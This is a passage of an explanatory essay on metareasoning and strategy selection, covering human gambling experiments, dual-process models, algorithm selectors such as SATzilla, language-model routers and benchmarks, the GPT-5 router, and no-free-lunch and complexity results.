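If people learn the value of thinking, they should stop when it isn't worth the time. In a second experiment by Lieder and Griffiths, 100 people had three four-minute blocks to win as many points as they could from gambles. In a quarter of the problems, every gamble was worth about 1,000 points, so the best approach was to pick one at random. It was best to skip all the other problems. Even a high-stakes problem, with outcomes between −1,000 and 1,000 points, took time that people could have used to reach the next easy 1,000 points.

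People looked at at least one payoff in 37% of problems in the first block and 19% in the last. They earned more points per second, but their average reward per decision didn't change significantly. None of the SSL, RELACS or SCADS models reproduced all of these changes. However, the new model matched people just as well without its problem features, so the evidence that people use such features comes mainly from the other experiments.

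The participants might just have been bored. A third experiment tested this by creating conditions in which people should learn to think more. A virtual casino at first offered some games worth up to 100 points and others worth up to 10, so the small games weren't worth much thought. The casino then stopped offering the large games. In most of the remaining games, participants could only lose points, and the small games became the only way to win any.

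Lieder and Griffiths had 144 participants after excluding people who had misunderstood the payoffs. Between the first and last blocks after the change, the share of small games that participants examined rose from 49% to 59%, and the number of payoffs they looked at per small game rose from about 5.0 to 6.4. They looked at slightly fewer payoffs in the hopeless games. Boredom can't explain why effort rose in one kind of game and fell in the other. But participants still ignored about four in ten of the small games, the only ones they could win, so their metareasoning was far from perfect.

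The model learns when to use each strategy, but not the strategies themselves. For the gambling problems, the researchers gave it ten strategies from Payne and colleagues. In two experiments they added choosing at random, and in the first of these they also added skipping. They chose the features too. If the list leaves out a good strategy, the maximum gain from metareasoning is smaller. *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* notes that earlier work had identified people's strategies by hand, and tries to discover effective ones that researchers may have missed.

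### How many strategies are worth having?

A longer list raises that ceiling but makes choosing harder. Milli, Lieder and Griffiths (2017), in *When Does Bounded-Optimal Metareasoning Favor Few Cognitive Systems?*, asked how many systems an agent with limited resources should have. They studied a single choice between two alternatives and a planning problem with uncertain results. The best number of systems depended on how much the environment varied and how much of the agent's resources metareasoning used.

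For example, suppose problems need anything from 0 to 12 minutes of thought, all equally likely, and each strategy is a fixed thinking time. An agent with one strategy must always think for 12 minutes, which wastes 6 minutes on average. If it can choose between 6 and 12 minutes, it wastes 3 on average. With *n* evenly spaced strategies, it wastes 6/*n* minutes. Now suppose each strategy after the first adds a fixed amount of time to the choice. The table gives the average total time lost to wasted thought and choosing, in minutes.

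| Number of strategies | Varied problems, choosing costs 2 minutes per extra strategy | Varied problems, choosing costs 0.6 minutes | Similar problems, choosing costs 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 6.0 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 3.3 | 6.5 |

The similar problems all need between 8 and 12 minutes, so one strategy is enough because a second would save little time. When the problems vary more, two strategies are best if each extra one adds between 1 and 3 minutes to the choice. If it adds less, a third strategy is worth having, and if it adds more, the agent should keep to one.

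Milli and colleagues found that when two systems are optimal, one is fast and makes more errors, and the other is slow and accurate. This resembles the dual-process theories of psychology, which divide the mind into a quick, intuitive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2. *A rational reinterpretation of dual-process theories* proposes that having two systems, rather than more or fewer, may be a rational compromise between flexibility and the effort of choosing which to use, and finds that this holds under a plausible range of conditions.

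The argument explains why a mind might have two systems, but doesn't establish that ours does. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of fast decision-making in AI, reports that the psychologist Magda Osman argued that a single system with continuously varying properties fits the evidence equally well. The survey still describes the division as a useful metaphor. For an AI designer, the more useful result is that the right number of strategies depends on how much computation it takes to choose among them. If a trained selector can choose with very little computation, it can make good use of more strategies than a person could.

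### When the environment changes

Using a learned selector takes little computation because it relies on past experience, but this also makes it slow to adjust when conditions change. In the casino experiment, people needed minutes of play to adjust. The alternative is to work out how well each strategy would do under current conditions. This allows an immediate adjustment, but the evaluation may take as much time as a good choice would save.

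Mills, Gershman and Tenenbaum (2025), in *Strategy selection in complex tasks through adaptive integration*, propose that people combine the two, starting from what experience has taught them and adding a limited amount of fresh evaluation that varies with the situation. They tested this model with a video game in which players cross a grid of moving colored tiles while obeying complex rules about the order of the colors. Players quickly found simplifying strategies, such as stepping only on red tiles, and switched when a change in the game favored different ones. The combined model fitted their choices better than a model of learning from experience alone, but the paper is a one-page conference abstract and doesn't report how much better.

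### Machines that choose how to solve a problem

Jessica Hamrick and colleagues built an early machine version, described in *Metacontrol for Adaptive Imagination-Based Optimization* (2017). Their agent had to steer a spaceship past planets whose gravity bent its course. Before acting, it could try out actions in internal simulations. A "metacontroller", trained by trial and error, decided how many simulations to run and which predictive model to use for each one. The models differed in reliability and how much computation they required.

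The system learned nearly everything else, including how to propose actions and, for some of the models, how to predict the results of those actions. The researchers supplied the set of models and the penalty for consulting each one. The trained metacontroller ran more simulations on harder problems, and its combined penalty for errors and computation was lower than that of agents with a fixed policy. The tests by Callaway and colleagues and by Budd and colleagues lacked such a comparison, but this one covers only a single simulated task.

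SOFAI, short for "Slow and Fast AI", is based directly on dual-process theory. Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, in *Fast, slow, and metacognitive thinking in AI* (2025), tested it on finding a route through a grid. The system loses 4 points for each move and 50 for breaking a hidden constraint, and gains 10 for reaching the goal. A fast solver suggests either the move that has worked best in the past or, with an adjustable probability, a random one. A slow solver deliberates, switching its attention between avoiding penalties and keeping the route short.

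A metacognitive module decides which solver makes each move:

1. The fast solver proposes a move. The module accepts it if the route so far is going about as well as usual and the fast solver's record is good enough.
2. Otherwise, the module checks whether there is time to run the slow solver. If there isn't, it accepts the proposed move.
3. If there is time, it runs the slow solver when the expected improvement outweighs the expected cost in time. Occasionally it picks a solver at random, to keep exploring.

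Between routes, the module can also replay old problems using only the slow solver. If the replayed routes are better than the original ones, the module becomes more likely to use the slow solver in future.

The researchers wrote this decision rule by hand, along with its thresholds and a "risk aversion" setting. The system learned the fast solver's preferences, the expected results of each solver, and the adjustment from replaying old routes. SOFAI is therefore only partly an example of learned metareasoning. The user sets the risk aversion, and raising it from its lowest to its highest value reduced broken constraints from 1.75 to 0.94 per route and increased the slow solver's share of moves from 22% to 34%.

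Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues report that SOFAI outperformed the slow solver in speed and quality. Their additional tests, on a different computer, don't fully support this. The table gives averages from both sets of tests for a fast solver that moved at random a quarter of the time. Rewards closer to zero are better.

| Method | Main tests: time (ms) | Main tests: reward | Additional tests: time (ms) | Additional tests: reward |
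|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast solver only | 1.3 | −453 | 1.6 | −503 |
| Slow solver only | 236 | −208 | 101 | −158 |
| SOFAI | 70 | −122 | 34 | −196 |

In the main tests, SOFAI got better results than the slow solver in less than a third of the time, which would count as shifting the frontier. In the additional tests, it was again about three times as fast, but its routes were worse. This was true of all 30 versions the researchers tried with the same number of forbidden moves, so SOFAI only traded quality for speed in those tests. With fewer forbidden moves and a fast solver that never moved at random, its best version did about as well as the slow solver in a fifth of the time. Results varied greatly from route to route in every test.

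Some of the gain probably comes from better practice rather than better choices between solvers. In SOFAI, the fast solver learns from every move the system makes, including the slow solver's good ones, whereas on its own it learns only from its own moves. Over 500 routes, SOFAI came to rely mainly on the fast solver, as long as that solver wasn't too random. Similarly, a person who has learned to drive stops thinking about each movement.

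A version of SOFAI that ran the slow solver on a fixed share of moves, chosen at random, would get the same kind of practice without metareasoning. The researchers compared SOFAI only with using one solver for every move, so their results can't separate the benefit of choosing well between the solvers from the benefit of having both.

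## How much is gained by choosing a method for each problem?

The tests of SOFAI couldn't isolate the benefit of choosing well. Researchers in algorithm selection measure this benefit by comparing a selector, on the same problems, with the best single method and with the best method for each problem. Selectors for logic and optimization problems have often achieved more than half of the possible gain over the best single method. In large recent comparisons, selectors that choose among language models have usually achieved less than a fifth.

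### The algorithm selection problem

The computer scientist John Rice set out the algorithm selection problem in 1976, but practical methods for solving it took decades to arrive, according to Kerschke, Hoos and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Algorithm Selection*. The problem has four parts:

- *Instances* are the individual problems to solve.
- *Features* are facts about an instance that a program can measure before solving it.
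- *Algorithms* are the available methods.
- A *performance measure* gives each algorithm a score on each instance, such as its running time.

A selector takes an instance's features and returns one algorithm. The aim is to find the selector with the best total performance over all instances. In Lieder and Griffiths's sorting experiment, the instances were lists, the features were their length and initial order, the algorithms were the two sorting methods, and the performance measure was time.

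If two instances have the same features, a selector has to treat them alike, even if different algorithms suit them. The best per-instance choice doesn't have this limit, because it assumes knowledge of how every algorithm performed on each instance. A selector that falls short of it is therefore not necessarily badly designed.

### How SATzilla works

SATzilla, one of the first well-known selectors, chooses among programs for Boolean satisfiability (SAT). Solving a SAT problem means determining whether some combination of true and false values for a formula's variables makes the formula true. Some SAT solvers search systematically through a tree of combinations, which suits structured formulas from industry. Others start with a complete guess and keep changing it, which suits randomly generated formulas.

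SATzilla's designers first run every solver on many sample formulas and record how long each one takes. They then fit a statistical model for each solver that predicts its running time from a formula's features. Given a new formula, SATzilla goes through four steps:

1. It runs one or two "presolvers" for a short, fixed time. Many easy formulas need nothing more.
2. If the formula is still unsolved, it calculates the features, such as the number of variables. If this fails or takes too long, it turns to a backup solver.
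3. It predicts how long each solver would take.
4. It runs the solver with the shortest predicted time. If that solver crashes, it tries the next best.

The first step saves the time that selection would take. *The Algorithm Selection Competitions 2015 and 2017* (Lindauer, van Rijn and Kotthoff, 2018) reports that calculating some features of industrial formulas can use more than half of the total time limit. That time is wasted on a formula that almost any solver could finish in a second.

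SATzilla won several first places in SAT competitions in 2009 and 2012. The organizers then barred such combined systems for some years to turn attention back to individual solvers.

### The share of the gap closed

Researchers usually report a selector's success as the share of the possible gain that it achieves:

share of the gap closed = (selector's score − best fixed choice) / (best per-case choice − best fixed choice)

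In the earlier example with fast and careful methods, the selector that was right 80% of the time scored 7, halfway between 6 and 8, so it closed half of the gap. A selector that does worse than the best fixed choice has a negative share. The share doesn't measure the size of the gap, so closing 90% of a 0.3-point gap gains fewer points than closing 30% of a 2-point gap.

According to Kerschke and colleagues, leading selectors have closed between 25% and 96% of the gap on problems like SAT. They give two conditions for a large gain. First, the algorithms that do best on some instances must do badly on others, which creates the gap. Second, there must be features that are quick to calculate and help predict which algorithm will do best, so that a selector can close the gap.

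A system can also exploit the complementary strengths of different algorithms without a selector. Running them all in parallel and stopping when the first one finishes takes about as long as always choosing the fastest algorithm, but it requires hardware for each one. If the algorithms take turns on one computer instead, the total time is roughly the fastest algorithm's time multiplied by the number of algorithms. With only a few algorithms, this can be a reasonable approach, and a selector is worth having only if it does better.

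### The competitions of 2015 and 2017

Two competitions tested selectors on a wide range of problems. In 2015, the organizers trained and ran the entrants' systems on 13 sets of problems, most of them SAT. In 2017, entrants received full results for some instances and only the features for others, and submitted their choices for the second group. Eight of that year's 11 sets were new to the entrants.

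All eight entries in 2015 closed more than half of the gap on average, and the winner, a descendant of SATzilla, closed 63%. The 2017 winner, ASAP.v2, closed 62%. But the 2017 competition tested each system only once, and ASAP.v2 was lucky. When Lindauer and colleagues reran it with 1,500 random seeds on the set of problems where it had done best, under 0.5% of the runs did as well as its official entry. A typical run would have put it in third place, behind an entry that closed 57%.

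Selection can also make results worse. Two of the eight entries in 2017 did much worse than always using the best fixed choice, closing an average of −110% and −151% of the gap. Two more closed less than 10%, partly because of a software fault. With the fault fixed, the affected system closed 43%.

On the 2017 problems scored on time, choosing the best method for each problem would have been on average 31.8 times as fast as always using the best single method. Part of this speedup comes from the scoring, which counted each unsolved problem as taking ten times the time limit. The table shows the possible speedup for each of five sets and the share of the gap that entrants closed.

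| Type of problem (2017) | Possible speedup | Gap closed by median entry | Gap closed by best entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantified logic formulas | 265 times | 57% | 85% |
| Constraint problems | 61 times | 59% | 95% |
| Finding the structure of Bayesian networks | 41 times | 75% | 85% |
| Industrial SAT formulas | 13 times | 23% | 35% |
| Mixed-integer programs | 11 times | 44% | 51% |

A selector can close most of a very large gap and still be far from perfect. If perfect choice takes 1 minute and the best fixed choice takes 31.8, a selector that closes 62% of the gap takes 12.7 minutes. It is 2.5 times as fast as the best fixed choice but takes nearly 13 times as long as perfect choice. A few bad picks can cause most of this delay, because the wrong solver may run out of time before it solves the problem.

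In the least successful cases, one of the two conditions failed. In one 2017 set, entrants had to pick a machine learning method for each dataset, using simple facts about the data. Even perfect choice would have improved the results by only 2%, and six of the eight entries gained almost nothing or made the results worse. For randomly generated SAT formulas in 2015, perfect choice seemed to offer a 12-fold speedup, but most entries did no better than the best fixed choice. Many of the solvers make random moves, and the data came from a single run of each solver per formula, so the "best" solver for a formula was often just the one that had been lucky, which no feature could predict.

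No single selector was best everywhere, either. The 2015 winner had an average rank of 1.4 on SAT problems but 6.5 out of 8 on the rest. Picking the best 2017 entry for each set of problems would have raised the average share of the gap closed from 62% to 71%, but a system for choosing among selectors would need more computation and could make mistakes of its own. Extra tuning didn't help much. Giving one 2015 system 48 hours of training instead of 12 raised its share from 61% to 62.5%.

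### A recent test on the traveling salesman problem

*Graph Neural Network-based Algorithm Selection for the Traveling Salesman Problem* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a neural network that chooses among five programs that look for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The network learns useful features directly from the cities' positions, so nobody has to design them by hand. The researchers trained it on 700 maps and tested it on 300 others, with time limits of 10 and 60 seconds.

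The researchers trained 14 versions for each time limit, each with a different way of scoring errors during training. The best version closed 73.3% of the gap at 10 seconds and 65.8% at 60 seconds, while the median version closed about 32% and 21%. The best version's figures look better than the competition results, but the researchers picked it using the same 300 maps on which they reported its performance. The scoring method that did best at 10 seconds did worst at 60, where it fell well below the best fixed choice.

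The programs also differed little at the longer time limit. At 60 seconds, the best fixed program matched the best result on 96.3% of the maps, so selection could do better on only 11 maps. The selected version did better than the fixed program on nine maps and worse on four. At 10 seconds, it did better on 154 and worse on 15, which is much stronger evidence that selection helped. This is consistent with selection being most useful when time is short, since the programs differ more in how quickly they find a good route than in the quality of the route they eventually find.

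The scores are also relative, because the researchers rescaled the five programs' results on each map. A trivial difference in distance on one map can therefore count as much as a large one on another, so we can't infer from a high share of the gap closed how many miles a salesman would save.

### Choosing among language models

Routing applies Rice's framework to language models. The instances are questions, the algorithms are models, and the selector is called a router. (Routers that choose among the parts of a single network are a separate matter.) The features usually come from an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for questions with similar meanings.

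In one large comparison, *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested routers on two groups of models. The first group had 20 small models with about 7 billion parameters each, tested on 15 datasets covering mathematics, coding, logic, general knowledge and emotion recognition. The second had 13 leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, tested on 10 harder datasets. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

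| Policy | 20 small models | 13 leading models |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 68.01 | 65.96 |
| Best router | 71.94 | 68.58 |
| Best single model for each dataset | 73.10 | 69.16 |
| Perfect choice for each question | 91.64 | 85.66 |

For the small models, the best router gained 3.93 of a possible 23.63 percentage points, or about 17%. For the leading models, it achieved about 13% of the possible gain. In both groups, it did slightly worse than a simple rule that assigns one model to each dataset.

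The best router, Avengers, was also one of the simplest. It sorts the training questions into 64 groups by similarity and records which model did best in each. It then sends each new question to the model that did best in the nearest group, and needs no neural network training of its own. More elaborate routers did about as well or worse, and one scored only 61.33 with the small models, well below the best single model.

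The automatic router from OpenRouter, a commercial service that gives access to many companies' models, did even worse. It could choose from a larger group of models, including GPT-5, but averaged 49.67, about a quarter less than always using GPT-5. It also cost less, so it may have been designed for a different balance between accuracy and cost, but some single models in the test were both cheaper and more accurate.

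Routing did better at saving money. A version of Avengers that also considers price matched GPT-5's accuracy for up to 31.7% less, which shifts the frontier between accuracy and cost. Li and colleagues chose the cheapest suitable setting after seeing the test results, so a company that had to choose in advance might save less. Perfect routing would have been far more accurate than GPT-5 for less than a fifth of its cost, since a cheap model could answer many of the questions.

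### Why routers miss most of the gain

Researchers have proposed three explanations for this large remaining gap. The first is that a question alone doesn't reveal which model will answer it correctly. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 routing methods on five collections of questions. The top five methods differed by only 0.22 percentage points on average, yet all were 10 to 30 points below perfect choice. One of the strongest simply looked up the most similar past questions and used what had worked for them.

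The routers seem to learn mainly which models are good overall. Correct answers to hard questions, which few models could answer, were spread more evenly among the models, but the routers chose much the same models for these as for questions in general. Hard questions made up 9% to 43% of the collections but accounted for 53% to 81% of the gap. Two routers could choose different models for as many as 70% of questions and still have almost the same accuracy, because each was right about as often as the other on the questions that only one of them got right.

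Lu and colleagues then tried to improve the routers by increasing the training data from about 23,000 questions to 302,000, using a larger network to read the questions, and training that network specifically for routing. Together these changes raised the average accuracy of eight routers by 1.24 points, which left them 13.27 points below perfect choice. With the same extra data, looking up similar questions did as well as the average trained router. Lu and colleagues suggest letting routers see part of each model's attempt before choosing. This would give the routers better information, but selection would take more computation because several models would have to run.

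These failures don't prove that the information is missing from the question. Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, distinguish three quantities: the gain possible with perfect hindsight, the gain the best possible router could achieve from the question alone, and the gain a trained router actually achieves. The second lies between the other two, but nobody knows where. In their tests of eight small models, the best router that saw only the question recovered between 7.5% and 14.4% of the gap, though a better router might recover more.

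The second explanation is luck. Suppose two models each have an even chance of answering a question correctly, independently of each other. At least one will be right 75% of the time, which is the score from choosing between them with perfect hindsight. No router can score more than 50% on average, because nothing about the question indicates which model will be right. Part of the measured gap could therefore come from lucky answers, as it did for the random SAT solvers.

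The evidence suggests that luck in single answers explains only a small part of the gap between perfect choice and the best router. Lu and colleagues collected ten answers from each of nine models to each of 5,000 questions, and counted a model as correct on a question only if most of its answers were. The score for perfect choice fell from 82.7% to 81.7%, which shrank the gap by only about 7%. They didn't recalculate the router's score in the same way, so the exact figure is uncertain, but luck clearly can't account for most of the gap in this test.

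Repeated answers don't rule out another kind of luck, though, because a model may choose the right multiple-choice option every time for a bad reason. If 20 models each settled on one of four options at random, at least one would be right on 99.7% of questions. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four options, the best small model in LLMRouterBench scored 59%, while choosing the best model for each question would have scored 97%. Some of that difference probably comes from models that consistently picked the correct option by luck. A router could gain from those answers only by predicting which model would be lucky on each question.

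The third explanation is that most of the useful differences between models depend on the type of task. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, Lee (2026) gave 294 questions to 14 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. The questions covered seven types of task, such as mathematics, coding and extracting facts from documents, in Korean, English and Hindi. Lee ran the test twice with identical settings, and 5.37% of the individual scores changed. To reduce the effect of these changes, Lee counted an answer as correct only if the model was right both times.

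By this measure, better choices could have corrected 29 of the best single model's errors. Assigning one model to each type of task would correct 21 of them, and allowing a different model for each language would correct two more. Correcting the other six would require a router that examines each question individually. Lee also describes a fixed table of assignments that got 262 of the 294 questions right for $3.33, while the best single model got 245 right for $7.69.

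Lee's title overstates how far this result extends. Lee chose and tested the assignments on the same 294 questions, which makes them look better than they would on new questions. Each type of task also came from a single dataset, so the assignments may reflect quirks of the datasets. In the far larger LLMRouterBench, choosing the best model for each dataset closed only about 22% of the gap for small models and 16% for leading ones. Lu and colleagues likewise found that the best router was still 6.5 to 15.6 points below perfect choice within each main type of task.

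Task type better explains the gains routers already achieve. The best router for the small models in LLMRouterBench gained 3.93 points over the best single model, while the rule that assigns one model to each dataset gained 5.09. So far, routers have mostly learned to recognize the type of question. The rest of the gap lies within the datasets, and to close it they would need to predict which model can answer each question.

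### The GPT-5 router

In August 2025, OpenAI introduced a router to ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. The router chose between two GPT-5 models: a fast one for most questions and a slower reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. According to the GPT-5 system card, the choice depended on the type of conversation, its complexity, whether the task needed tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on records of when users switched models, which responses they preferred and how often answers were correct. The router was therefore a selector with a learned policy, used at a far larger scale than any of the experiments above.

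The router raised the share of ChatGPT's free users who used a reasoning model on a given day from less than 1% before GPT-5 to 7% soon after. In December 2025, *Wired* reported that OpenAI had withdrawn the router for free users, who would get the fast model unless they asked for reasoning. Reasoning models use much more computing power and can take minutes to answer, and *Wired* reported that most consumers preferred not to wait, even for a better answer. A person familiar with the matter told the magazine that the router had reduced ChatGPT's number of daily users.

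The rise in reasoning and the withdrawal don't show that the router chose badly, because neither measures how often it picked the model with the better answer. As in the earlier two-part example, misjudging the drawbacks of thinking longer can lead to a bad choice even when everything else is judged correctly. A router that predicts the quality of the answers exactly can still choose reasoning too often if it underestimates how much users dislike waiting.

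Better features or more training could correct wrong predictions about the answers, but a router that misjudges how much users mind waiting needs a different objective. OpenAI's training signals may have been poorly suited to finding that objective. Measured correctness doesn't reflect waiting time at all, and a preference between two finished answers may not either. Switching to the fast model shows some impatience, but a user who gives up and closes the app leaves no switch or preference for the router to learn from.

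## What do theorems say cannot be escaped?

Better data and a better objective might fix many of a router's mistakes, but some limits apply to every selector, however well it is trained. The most famous come from the "no free lunch" theorems, which critics of general AI often cite. These theorems rule out very little in practice, because they give patternless problems as much weight as the problems people and machines actually meet. Some less famous results also apply to realistic problems. They concern how hard it is to choose the best computations, how much worse a selector does when it doesn't know the right setting in advance, and how tasks that share parts of a network interfere with each other.

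### The no-free-lunch theorem

In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready proved a theorem about search, in which an algorithm tests one option after another to find a good one. Suppose two algorithms test the same number of options, and neither tests any option twice. If every possible problem counts equally, they do equally well:

average score of one algorithm over all problems = average score of any other algorithm over all problems

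Wolpert had published a similar result for learning from examples in 1996. A small example illustrates both results. Three points, A, B and C, are each labeled yes or no, which gives eight possible labelings. An algorithm searching for a yes finds one on its first look in four of the eight, whichever point it tries first. It succeeds within two looks in six of them and within three looks in seven. No algorithm does better, even if it uses the labels it has seen to choose the next point.

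Suppose a learner is given the labels of A and B and has to predict the label of C. One rule predicts that C has the same label as B, and another predicts the opposite. A selector could check which rule would have correctly predicted B's label from A's, then use that rule for C. This is a small version of cross-validation, the standard way to choose a learning method by testing it on examples it hasn't trained on. A perverse selector would run the same check but use the rule that failed.

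| Labels of A and B | Same as B | Opposite of B | Selector using the rule that worked | Selector using the rule that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Yes, no | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| No, yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| No, no | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Each row covers two labelings, one where C is yes and one where C is no. Any prediction is right in exactly one of them, so each of the four methods is right on four of the eight labelings.

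The sensible selector always gives C the same label as A, so it is one more rule. The theorem therefore covers metareasoning too, because a system that chooses among methods is still a single algorithm that turns data into predictions. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) describes one scientist who picks methods by cross-validation and another who picks whichever method did worst. Over all possible problems, neither has an advantage.

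### Why the theorem doesn't settle the dispute

The result depends on counting every labeling equally. Suppose instead that the constant and alternating labelings (yes-yes-yes, no-no-no, yes-no-yes and no-yes-no) each occur 20% of the time, and the other four each occur 5% of the time. The two simple rules are still right half the time, but the sensible selector is now right 80% of the time, 30 percentage points more than the best fixed choice, because it errs only on the four rarer labelings.

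Unequal weights alone don't justify this selector, though. If the other four labelings were the common ones, it would be right only 20% of the time and the perverse selector 80%. Wolpert stresses that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it fits the problems it meets, so anyone who prefers one algorithm has to assume something about those problems.

Igel and Toussaint (2003), in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the exact condition under which all search algorithms perform equally well on average over a set of problems. The problems must be equally likely, and swapping values between points must always produce another problem in the set. For example, suppose exactly one of three points, A, B and C, is labeled "yes", and each is equally likely to be the one. The three possible labelings meet the condition, and every search order takes two looks on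 average to find the yes. If C is never the yes, and A and B are equally likely, the condition fails. Checking A and B first takes 1.5 looks on average, while starting with C takes 2.5. Igel and Toussaint report that sets that meet the condition are a negligible share of all possible sets, and that practical classes of problems are unlikely to be among them.

Real data also have structure that learners can use. Kolmogorov complexity measures structure by the length of the shortest program that produces the data. Random data almost never have a short program. At most one random yes/no sequence in 512 has a program ten or more bits shorter than itself. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the labels of real datasets and found that most of the labels were highly compressible.

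Neural networks also favor simple answers, which helps explain why one design can work on many kinds of problem. Goldblum and colleagues trained networks designed for images on tables of data, such as records of airline delays, by turning each column into a pixel. The networks did well even though neighboring pixels were unrelated. The language model GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences as the formulas behind them became more complex. Even untrained networks with random weights tended to produce simple sequences.

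Wolpert had already replied to earlier arguments from simplicity that they assume simple problems are more likely, which is consistent with the theorem. He is correct, but evidence from real data makes that assumption reasonable. AISafety.info, an educational site, points out that a general AI has to perform well only in our universe.

Choosing among a huge number of methods needn't require much data, either. Goldblum and colleagues use a standard limit on how far a method's measured error rate can differ from its true one:

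largest likely difference = √[(ln *M* + ln(1/*δ*)) / 2*n*]

Here *M* is the number of candidate methods, *n* is the number of test examples and *δ* is the chance that the guarantee fails. With 100 million candidates, 20,000 examples and a 1% chance of failure, the difference is at most 2.4 percentage points. Goldblum and colleagues give a looser bound of 3.4 points. The bound depends only on the logarithm of *M*, so adding candidates increases it only slightly.

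But this calculation is for the best fixed choice. Choosing case by case requires more data because there are many more possible policies. A selector that assigns one of 20 models to each of 64 groups of questions has 20⁶⁴ possible assignments. With 20,000 examples, the formula then allows a difference of about 7 points, which is more than the best router for small models in LLMRouterBench gained over the best single model. The true difference is usually much smaller, but the formula could not guarantee a gain as small as that router's from this many examples.

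### Hoel's broader principle

The no free lunch theorem doesn't imply Hoel's principle that adapting a mind to one task handicaps it at others, so the principle needs its own evidence. The theorem requires gains and losses to balance only over all possible problems. The losses may fall on problems nobody cares about, or they may be small and widely spread. Wolpert notes that one algorithm can beat another by a wide margin on some problems without ever losing to it by that much. So the theorem allows one mind to be better than another at every useful task.

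Hoel's essay on The Intrinsic Perspective first states the principle cautiously: a mutation that helps an organism in its current environment will "often, perhaps always" make it less fit for others. It also makes a stronger claim, that changing a brain or network to suit current problems "necessarily" makes it worse at other types of problem. The stronger claim is false, because training on one task can improve performance on another when the two share structure, as even Goldfeder and colleagues accept.

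The cautious version may be true, but how often it holds is an empirical question. Hoel's main evidence from AI is a study by Julian Togelius in which no game-playing program did well across a range of computer games. Those programs were simple, and Hoel has since conceded that individual agents now do well at many tasks. A reader commenting on the essay adds that humans are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems.

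Hoel expects the principle to matter most when environments change often and many different conditions are likely. This is plausible for a mind with one fixed setting, but a selector also has the most to gain in those environments. Variety lowers the score of the best fixed setting, which leaves more room to improve by choosing case by case.

### Choosing the best computations is itself hard

Even on realistic problems, finding the best way to divide up thinking time can take too long to be useful. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2003) proved this for three basic kinds of metareasoning. In one of its examples, a newspaper company has five hours overnight to improve its delivery routes in three cities. It knows how much it would save by spending any given time on each city. With five hours it can save at most 2.5 units, for instance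 by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours, it could save 4 by spending them all on the third city. The company therefore can't find the best six-hour plan by adding an hour to the best five-hour plan.

This problem is NP-complete. Unless P = NP, which nobody has proved or disproved, no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. The problem is easy if each hour spent on a city saves less than the hour before, because the company can then give each hour to the city where it saves the most. But Conitzer and Sandholm point out that real algorithms often need setup time before they improve anything. Others stall, then start improving again after switching to a different kind of change.

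Uncertainty makes metareasoning harder still. In another example, a robot comes to a gap that could be a staircase, a hole or a canyon, and must identify it before trying to cross. If it has time for one test, it should check whether it is indoors, which could prove that the gap is a staircase. If it has time for two, it should first drop something into the gap, and check whether it is indoors only if it hears the object land. The best first test therefore depends on all the tests that could follow. Planning such tests is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

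These results concern perfect choices in the worst case, and Conitzer and Sandholm write that the results are "not intended as an argument against metareasoning". A system can settle for a good approximation. For instance, Callaway and colleagues' learned policy did almost as well as the best possible policy when choosing among options.

Perfect metareasoning may not be worthwhile even when it is feasible. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) proves that perfect metareasoning takes only polynomial time for a common class of planning problems. But it still takes appreciably more computation than the planning itself, so the system has to decide how to divide its time between the two. Making that decision also takes time, so the system has to decide how long to spend on it, and so on without end.

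To avoid this regress, a system must at some level follow a rule without first working out whether the rule is worth using. A trained policy can be that rule, but this moves part of the difficulty into training, where developers must decide how much computation to use and which problems to train the policy on.

### The price of not knowing the right setting

A selector often has to infer the right setting from the same data it needs to solve the problem. In some statistical problems, this provably leads to larger errors than knowing the setting in advance. Suppose a statistician wants to estimate the height of a curve at one point, using noisy measurements along its length. Averaging over a wide stretch reduces the noise but can flatten a real bump, so the best width depends on how smooth the curve is.

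Lepski in 1990, and Brown and Low in 1996, showed that not knowing a curve's smoothness increases the error of estimates even when only two levels of smoothness are possible. According to *Minimax and Adaptive Inference in Nonparametric Function Estimation* (2012), if a method does as well as possible on the smoother kind of curve, its squared error on the rougher kind must exceed the best achievable by a factor that grows at least as fast as (log *n*)^(2*s*/(1 + 2*s*)). Here *n* is the number of measurements and *s* is the smoothness of the rougher curve. This happens because a rough curve can have a bump that barely shows in the data, and a method that averages widely enough to do well on smooth curves will sometimes average the bump away.

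Suppose the rougher curve has a limited slope (*s* = 1) and the smoother one has a slope that changes at a limited rate (*s* = 2). The table compares each method's squared error with that of a method that is given the smoothness. It assumes a billion measurements and ignores constant factors, so the numbers are only a guide to how quickly the penalties grow.

| Method | Error on the smoother curve | Error on the rougher curve |
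|---|---|---|
| Always assume the smoother curve | 1 | 250 |
| Always assume the rougher curve | 16 | 1 |
| Adapt to the data | 1 | 7.5 |

No selector can match the best choice in every case here, but adapting still has a smaller worst-case penalty than either fixed assumption. This advantage requires plenty of data. With a million measurements, the worst-case penalty is about 5.8 for adapting and 6.3 for always assuming the rougher curve.

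The penalty for adapting also depends on the goal. Some methods can adapt to unknown smoothness with almost no penalty if the aim is low average error over the whole curve rather than low error at one point. In other problems, the penalty grows as a power of *n*, much faster than a logarithm.

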